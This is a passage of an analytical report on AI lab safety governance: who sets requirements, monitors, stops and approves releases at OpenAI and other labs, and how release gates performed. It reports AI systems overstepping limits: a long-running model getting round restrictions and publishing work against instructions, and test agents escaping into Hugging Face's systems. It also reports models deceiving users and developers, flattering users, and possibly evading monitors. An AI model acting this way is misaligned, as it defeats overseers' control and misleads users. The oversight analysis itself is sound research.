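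Knight broke the market access rule, so its case is not a fair test of the rule. Still, brokers had been subject to at least part of the rule for a year by then, and some still struggle with it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reported in *Market Access* in 2021 that some firms let a trading venue set the limits on their bond orders, and that some were not sure what those limits were. Its 2026 report, in a section called *Market Access Rule*, again lists firms that let an exchange or trading venue set limits without the firms' involvement. These examples cannot establish how common the practice is, but they show that a firm can have formal authority over a control while somebody else has the real authority.

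None of these rules determines who should own AI agents across finance. Article 190 covers rating systems and the Basel standard covers models of trading losses, so neither applies to an agent that answers customers or moves payments. An agent that sent share orders to an exchange would presumably fall under the market access rule, since SEC staff apply it to every order, including those generated by computers. The broker would then have to control the agent's limits, no matter who built it.

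## Who holds which powers at the AI labs?

At most big AI labs, senior executives decide whether to release a model, usually on the advice of safety staff. The labs' published policies contain much less about who designs, builds and runs the systems with the most access. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's safety group, and neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks names the teams that build its safeguards.

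### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, of December 2023, created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

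Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads it and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

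At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The Safety Advisory Group cannot refuse a deployment, so it is not quite a gate, but it may still have a lot of influence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CEO has the formal authority, but the group and whoever writes the two reports it depends on may each have some of the real authority.

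The group does settle a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The second power is important because developers find it harder to pass off a launch as a minor update when the reviewers decide what counts as minor.

The group's independence is weaker. The CEO or a designee appoints its members and chair, and members serve for one year unless reappointed. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable advice, but a member who hopes to be reappointed might follow it too closely. EU rules would not allow a bank's credit risk control unit to have so little independence.

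The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all of this. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance, so the board might have to withdraw a model that customers already use, which is far more expensive than delaying it. Other bodies may also have some influence. Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to those they considered responsible for overseeing safety: the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks mentions the council.

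The framework covers internal systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including significant agents that only staff use. It also covers an existing model if a significant change in how the company deploys it makes the earlier reports out of date. An internal agent like Larkfield's, built on a model that OpenAI had already reviewed, would not count as an advance in capability. Because the framework doesn't treat privilege as a criterion in its own right, the agent would get a review only if someone thought that giving it production credentials was a significant change.

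### An old framework and new requirements

The latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be Version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, after models being tested broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a new model called Astra showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

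OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that Astra had reached that level under the existing framework. In version 2, the instruction for a Critical model is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, without any description of what these would be. OpenAI has been announcing its new requirements in separate posts instead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework to codify such practices was still in progress. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

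This makes it hard to tell who sets the requirements. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework and leadership decides on them, but a blog post is not a change to the framework. Similarly, OpenAI wrote of Astra's release that "we believe" the model's safeguards are sufficient, without saying who made that judgement. The procedure implies that the group made a recommendation and the CEO or a designee made the decision, but a reader cannot tell whether they agreed.

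Whoever sets the requirements also needs a budget. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Preparedness Framework makes leadership responsible for providing resources, so a safety team could propose such a system but could not have funded it alone.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

For its research systems, OpenAI has now partly filled the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found over who may pause a model already in use. OpenAI said in August that automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all get an urgent alert. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the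 alert is a false alarm.

This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, and Knight Capital would have benefited from a similar one. Its weakness is that three teams share the duty. OpenAI does not say which of them makes the final decision if the research team wants more time, and each might assume that another will act.

OpenAI added technical support for this power in its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central system called Control Room can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher hasn't written a stop function into a program. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

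Control Room is a good example of a shared safety layer. Its maintainers do not need to understand each experiment. It would help to know which team runs the system and who may give the instruction.

The same November document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. During internal deployment, models can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code. Staff who use the coding agent Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, which sends actions that look risky back to the user. OpenAI has made this protection the default for everyone instead of asking a safety team to approve each agent.

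The table shows where the seven decision rights lie, going by the two frameworks and the announcements of August and November.

| Decision right | Who holds it at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Set requirements | The CEO or a designee, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework |
| Design | No team named |
| Build | No team named |
| Run | No team named |
| Monitor | Safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts from research systems; no single team named as responsible |
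| Stop | The same three teams, after an alert they cannot dismiss; an automatic stop in some cases |
| Approve release | The CEO or a designee, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |

The three rights with no named holder are the ones a safety team would need in order to own a deployment. OpenAI's safety staff may well hold them for some systems, and a company has ordinary security reasons not to publish who runs which systems. But an outsider can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI's safety staff own any of its most privileged systems.

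### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and that OpenAI gave this work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for hacking. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

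An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published this reply on 18 August.

In both accounts, a different person is in charge of each subject. The accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still amount to a team, which depends on facts neither side has given, such as whether the groups share a budget and plan their work together.

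OpenAI called the change streamlining, but The Next Web gives a safety argument for it. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Specialists who work beside the engineers also bring the benefits of early involvement. Specialisation also helps, since someone who can judge whether a model would help make a virus may know little about hacking a browser.

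The critics' main argument is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. This could matter because a model that can hack and act alone for long periods might get around monitoring and isolation, which OpenAI warns in its own framework could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. If the hacking specialists find that a new model can evade a monitor, someone has to tell the biology specialists, who may be relying on that monitor to catch people who ask for help with a weapon. Members of a single team would probably share this in ordinary conversation.

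But OpenAI has two other ways it could combine the specialists' findings. Jain supervises all three leaders, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's abilities in all the tracked areas. I doubt that either fully replaces specialists working side by side, because a summary can leave out a connection that nobody has noticed yet. Still, OpenAI loses less than it would if the specialists answered to separate bosses and no committee read all their results.

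The Next Web also overstates the Preparedness team's formal power when it argues that a named team used to own the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. Under version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, the CEO or a designee decides on release, and the Preparedness team has no decision of its own. OpenAI could therefore have disbanded the team without changing anyone's formal powers. Disbanding it might still have changed who has real authority, because the team's analysis shaped what the group and the CEO knew.

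Reporting lines matter more than the team's name. The Next Web says the new leaders sit inside the teams that ship the product, while OpenAI says they report to the head of safety. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July, when the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. So even if OpenAI is right about the new leaders, Jain may answer to an executive whom the company judges on research progress, and that executive could settle any conflict between progress and safety before it reaches the CEO. OpenAI's statement does not say who Jain reports to.

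The dispute attracted attention partly because OpenAI had already dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and its AGI readiness team. Jan Leike, who led superalignment until leaving in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. Leike knows the company well but had been gone for two years. But OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in early August, after the supposed disbanding, so some part of the company could still get a model delayed.

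### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Other labs have broadly similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among their shared features, but notes that each policy is distinct.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether to deploy it. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. If the two decide to go ahead with a model that needs stronger safeguards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

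The officer therefore helps make a decision on which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. In practice the difference may be small, since an officer who constantly disagreed with the chief executive would probably not last long. But because the officer formally shares the decision, the chief executive needs the officer's agreement or at least has to override a named decision-maker.

The officer is not necessarily independent of the people who build models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan could understand the evidence better than almost any outside reviewer and had the standing to make people listen, but he also had an interest in the research going well. Under the bank supervisors' tests of effective challenge, the appointment does much better on competence and influence than on incentives.

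Engineers elsewhere in the company build and run many of the protections. In August 2025, Anthropic said its Safeguards team writes usage policies, helps shape training, tests models and runs the classifiers that detect misuse. The team therefore owns some of the protections that other teams' products depend on. The officer's approval is then a check on the Safeguards team as well as on the product teams.

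### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other three companies published or updated frameworks in February 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, one or more corporate councils, including an AGI Safety Council, approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. Under Meta's, a leadership team decides on release and can also ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's, staff make a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it.

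| Company | Date of framework | Who decides on release | Who else has a formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The CEO or a designee | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | One or more corporate councils | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies the framework |
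| Meta | February 2025 | A leadership team | Research, product and specialist reviewers |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |

Companies often revise these documents, and later versions may divide the powers differently. The versions in the table mostly cover thresholds and approvals. They give little detail about who designs, builds and runs a particular internal agent, so readers cannot tell from them whether any of these companies lets its safety staff own one.

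A council brings in more kinds of knowledge than a single executive, but each member can leave the hard question to someone else. An executive deciding alone cannot do that, but is easier to pressure before a launch.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Union has gone further than the labs in separating these roles. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, divides responsibility for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from such models) into four parts.

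Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks, and the Code suggests giving it to a board committee or another independent body. Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. The Code suggests giving it to the executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, who can delegate parts of it to their managers. Support and monitoring goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate, and it belongs with someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

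This is the three lines scheme with the board added on top. The Code treats a company that follows the suggestions as having met this part of its commitments, but companies may organise themselves differently if that suits their structure.

The Code leans towards leaving ownership of risks with the people who build the models and having someone else monitor those risks. It does not rule out a safety team that builds and runs an agent. But the executive in charge of such a team would start to look like a risk owner, and the company would be wise to give support and monitoring to somebody else. If Larkfield's head of safety owned the coding agent, that person could not also be the chief risk officer.

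Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Kaplan's two jobs are an example of how the Code could affect a signatory. Under the Code's suggestions, a chief science officer would be a natural choice for risk owner, but not for support and monitoring.

### How OpenAI answers the Code

OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Code and California's SB 53. Its threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is lower than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

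Oversight is the only one of the four responsibilities that the document clearly assigns. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk there. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions, which the CEO or a designee makes. It does not say whether the Irish board could keep a model out of the EU if the CEO wanted to release it. A subsidiary's directors have their own legal duties but depend on the parent company for nearly everything they know about a model.

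OpenAI does not name an executive who owns systemic risk. The Safety Advisory Group does some of what the Code calls support and monitoring, but it is a committee of leaders from several functions, and OpenAI does not publish their names. Some of them may run research or product development. The document is the public summary of a fuller framework, so a version that regulators can read may include the names.

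The rules for changing the document are more precise. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and several other executives may propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed, and material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. Having lawyers check a document written to satisfy the law is sensible, but a safety specialist who wants a stricter requirement than the law demands would do better to seek it through the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI puts practices that go beyond its legal duties.

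Assurance is strongest for information security, where outside auditors examine OpenAI's controls against established standards. For risks from the models themselves, the company says it *may* seek outside experts' views. OpenAI went further in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors cannot vouch for systems that the company chooses not to show them.

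## How have the labs' release gates performed?

In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it had to withdraw the update within days. In September 2026 it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had done badly on safety tests. The outcomes seem to have differed mainly because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in 2025, but by 2026 its staff were testing for the behaviour that worried them in GPT-6.1 Astra. The public record is short, comes mostly from OpenAI, and rarely identifies the team that made a decision.

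### The flattering update to GPT-4o

After launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI kept adjusting its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Staff usually test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. One change in this update rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

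The model went through four kinds of check before launch. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do, and OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that staff could compare their reactions with those of users on the old one.

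The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned this work into a launch test.

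OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so readers cannot tell whether anyone responsible for safety objected. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

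That seems right in hindsight, but if testers find most updates slightly odd, a company that always acted on their doubts would release very little. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

A more basic problem is that the training rewarded thumbs-up ratings and the A/B test counted them, among other measures. A model that had learned to please people too much would therefore do well on both. The designers' conversations were the only check that found anything wrong, perhaps because they did not depend on what ordinary users liked.

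OpenAI started releasing its GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

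OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on computers it controlled. It could not do this with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), the company indefinitely postponed such a model that July to do more safety testing, and chief executive Sam Altman pointed out that it could not take the weights back after release. Approval matters much more for an open model because the company gives up most of its power to stop the model once it is released.

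After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say who may block a launch under the new rule. A tester who senses a problem still has to persuade whoever makes the decision.

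### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model only its staff could use had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes what happened when staff began to use it.

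In limited, monitored use, the model sometimes got around technical restrictions to finish a task, a problem the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable individually, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. In one case, the model published work outside the company against instructions.

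Tests built for shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal that the model could get around restrictions. It needed an hour to get around one, so a ten-minute test would have shown only repeated failed attempts.

OpenAI paused access. Its account, like its account of GPT-4o, uses "we" throughout and does not identify the team that noticed the behaviour or the person who ordered the pause. Staff then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. They also built a monitor that reads the whole session instead of judging each action separately. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

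OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI built the safeguards after studying these failures and then tested them on the same kinds of situation, so it is hard to infer much from the results about failures nobody has seen yet. The model also behaves somewhat randomly and may not attempt the same thing twice. The user who can dismiss the monitor's alarms is also the person waiting for the work, and a safety engineer might be slower to decide that an alarm was false.

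Even so, the rest of the arrangement worked better than the tests did. OpenAI had given the model only to a limited group, somebody was monitoring it, and somebody could stop it. Of the seven decision rights, monitoring and stopping mattered more here than approval. At Larkfield, the agent's trial would have been paused only if the tools team had noticed the problem and chosen to act.

OpenAI later moved part of its gate to before staff use a model. Its 3 September description of GPT-6 Astra's safety lists a new evaluation of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) that can block a model at that stage. As with sycophancy, OpenAI added a blocking test for a behaviour after that behaviour had caused trouble.

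### GPT-6 Astra is delayed

GPT-6 Astra had already been through an unusually strict review. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the model showed signs of critical hacking ability in August, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

The pauses affected much more than the release. OpenAI stopped some of its training of advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It paused some larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. It also kept a significant number of other workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

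In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). But after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the institute's finding that the model created fake identities to deceive software developers.

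Both results can be correct, because a model could easily behave better in everyday coding, which OpenAI simulated using its staff's work, and worse when given opportunities to attack, as in the institute's simulations. The institute's result is open to doubt, since the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

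### GPT-6.1 Astra is shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The cancellation came late, only days or weeks before the planned launch.

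Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also tended to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Otherwise it was an improvement, better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

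The reports describe the evidence this way but give no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's phrase for the result, which implies that the company had a standard but does not reveal what it was. The comparison with the predecessor is more informative. Requiring a new model to be no worse than the one already on sale is convenient, because product staff cannot easily argue that the standard is unrealistic. It is also a modest standard if the model already on sale has problems of its own, as the British tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest.

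It's harder to establish who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but the reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. The Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a designee, but it covers dangerous abilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were in its behavior, so this decision may have followed a different process. Safety researchers supplied the evidence and the head of safety systems defended the result, so safety staff clearly had influence, whatever their formal authority.

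The refusal hurt OpenAI. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the refusal became public a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also discusses the suspicion that OpenAI cancelled the launch for publicity. This is less likely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

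Still, OpenAI lost less than the word "scrapped" suggests, because it had GPT-6 Astra to sell and said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. Larkfield faced a harder choice in March, because its engineers already relied on the agent. A company can more easily refuse a launch when customers have a good substitute and staff can reuse most of the work.

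Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. OpenAI had a financial reason to release the model, and even if it keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not. That objection is an argument for government review, and reorganising OpenAI's safety teams would do little to address it.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is nevertheless the best public evidence that a late gate at an AI lab can stop a finished model. It also suggests that OpenAI changed its practice after GPT-4o. In early 2025 OpenAI used tests for deception mainly to track progress, but in 2026 deception was one of two reasons for refusing a launch. The promise of May 2025 may have contributed to this change, although the models had also become much more capable and the consequences of deception more serious.

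### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, by contrast, has given product teams more of the decisions at some of its gates. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes a change to the reviews of new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. These reviews cover the apps in general, so they are not how Meta decides whether to release an AI model.

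Previously, an update could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved it, and people did nearly all of the assessments. Internal documents from 2025 describe a plan to automate up to 90% of them. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants advice, but the team decides whether to request a human review.

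Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for new and complex questions, and auditing the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes the company as saying it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. But the internal documents showed Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are not obviously low-risk.

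Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger had also seen self-assessments become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic, arguing that a company that wants to be both fast and careful needs more AI because people can only do so much, but that people must check the AI.

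Automation could make reviews better or worse, depending largely on how well the questionnaire identifies the dangerous projects. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 projects have a serious problem, and that reviewers who spend an hour on each project find ten of the problems. If the same reviewers see only 100 projects, they can spend ten hours on each and might find 80% of the problems in those. They would then find 12 problems if the questionnaire selected 15 of the 20 bad projects, but only eight if it selected ten. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the AI system finds no problems by itself.

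Another weakness of the questionnaire is that the product team writes the answers. An engineer who gets an unwelcome instant decision could describe the project again in milder terms, much as the loan officers studied by Berg, Puri and Rocholl changed applicants' details. Meta could discourage this by keeping every version of the answers and having a person review any project with several versions.

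Allyn and Bond reported on the system while Meta was still introducing it, so their evidence concerns its design and not its results. Meta's audits could supply the results. The most useful figure would be the share of automated approvals that human auditors would have refused, for each kind of risk. One former employee said that outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously, which is a reason for pessimism. But that was also true under the old system, so human review had not been working especially well.

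### What labs require before internal use

Most public accounts of release gates are about releases to customers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked companies what they required before large numbers of their own staff could use a new model. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had formal risk management for internal use, but that the requirements were less strict than for public release. xAI said it had no formal requirements. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework's rules for models at the Critical level, and said it had no such model at the time.

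The institute also asked whether outside experts had finished their safety tests before this broad internal use began. One company said they had finished all of their tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) beforehand. Another said the outside tests finished afterwards.

The companies also differed in their safeguards during internal use. Zhipu AI reported five, including live monitoring and limits on who may use helpful-only models. xAI reported only that it logged its models' inputs and outputs and kept the logs for at least thirty days. Logs help show what went wrong, but they can prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time.

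The three companies' answers suggest that in 2025 a product team could often put a powerful model into internal use without passing the tests that would apply to a public release. But three companies are too few for general conclusions, and their answers describe policies, which staff may not always follow. OpenAI's answers are also out of date, because it has since said that Astra reached the Critical level and has introduced its blocking evaluation.

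### Reading a biased record

Outsiders learn about only some of the labs' decisions, and how they learn depends partly on the result. The table shows how outsiders learned of each decision and whether the company had a test that could have blocked the model for the problem in question.

| OpenAI model | Was there a blocking test for the problem? | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No | The flattering version reached ChatGPT's users |
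| Long-running internal model | No | OpenAI described the pause after restoring access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for hacking ability | OpenAI told Axios about the delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently, for deception and acting without permission | The Wall Street Journal reported it, then OpenAI confirmed it |

OpenAI announced the long-running model's mathematical success in May but did not describe the pause until July. Ray reports that OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Journal's story, so the company might otherwise have disclosed it later or not at all. A lab that delays a model by a month to repair it may never have a reason to announce the delay.

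The missing cases could make release gates look either better or worse than they are. Suppose ten of a lab's launches each have a serious flaw. In one scenario, reviewers find nine of the flaws, the lab quietly fixes eight and publicly cancels the ninth launch, and the tenth flaw makes the news. In another, reviewers find only one flaw and the lab publicly cancels that launch. Of the other nine flaws, one makes the news and eight cause trouble only inside the company. Outsiders see one success and one failure in both scenarios, although reviewers found 90% of the flaws in the first and 10% in the second.

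The effects of early involvement are even harder to see. If a safety engineer persuades a product team to leave out a dangerous feature, that feature never reaches the release gate, so there is no refusal to report. Public cases will therefore tend to understate what safety staff achieve before the gate, whether they own the system or only advise on it.

The public cases may also reflect OpenAI's openness more than how its gates compare with other labs'. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported models getting out of restricted test environments. A company that publishes fewer delays may have safer models, have weaker gates or disclose less.

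Even a complete list would leave some decisions impossible to check. Users discover a bad update after it launches, as they did with GPT-4o, but when a company shelves a model, nobody learns how much harm it would have done. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decision was correct or too cautious, and neither can the company.

Labs could reduce the bias without revealing anything sensitive. Each could publish how many models and internal systems its safety staff reviewed in a year, and how many of them it changed, delayed, refused or approved with a waiver. Counts for systems that never reach customers would be especially valuable, because users cannot discover failures in those systems.

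## What went wrong in the high-privilege systems used to test AI models?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but the tests continued. OpenAI has not said which team owned the tests. The case is therefore good evidence that someone must clearly have the power to stop a test, but we can't infer much from it about whether that should be a safety team. Anthropic's models also acted on real systems during tests, and the company sometimes took months to find out.

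### Testing with the safeguards off

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because a model's refusal to do a task is little evidence of whether it could. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

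According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model did most of the damage. Only a few staff used the model and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a gate on public release would not have covered it. OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

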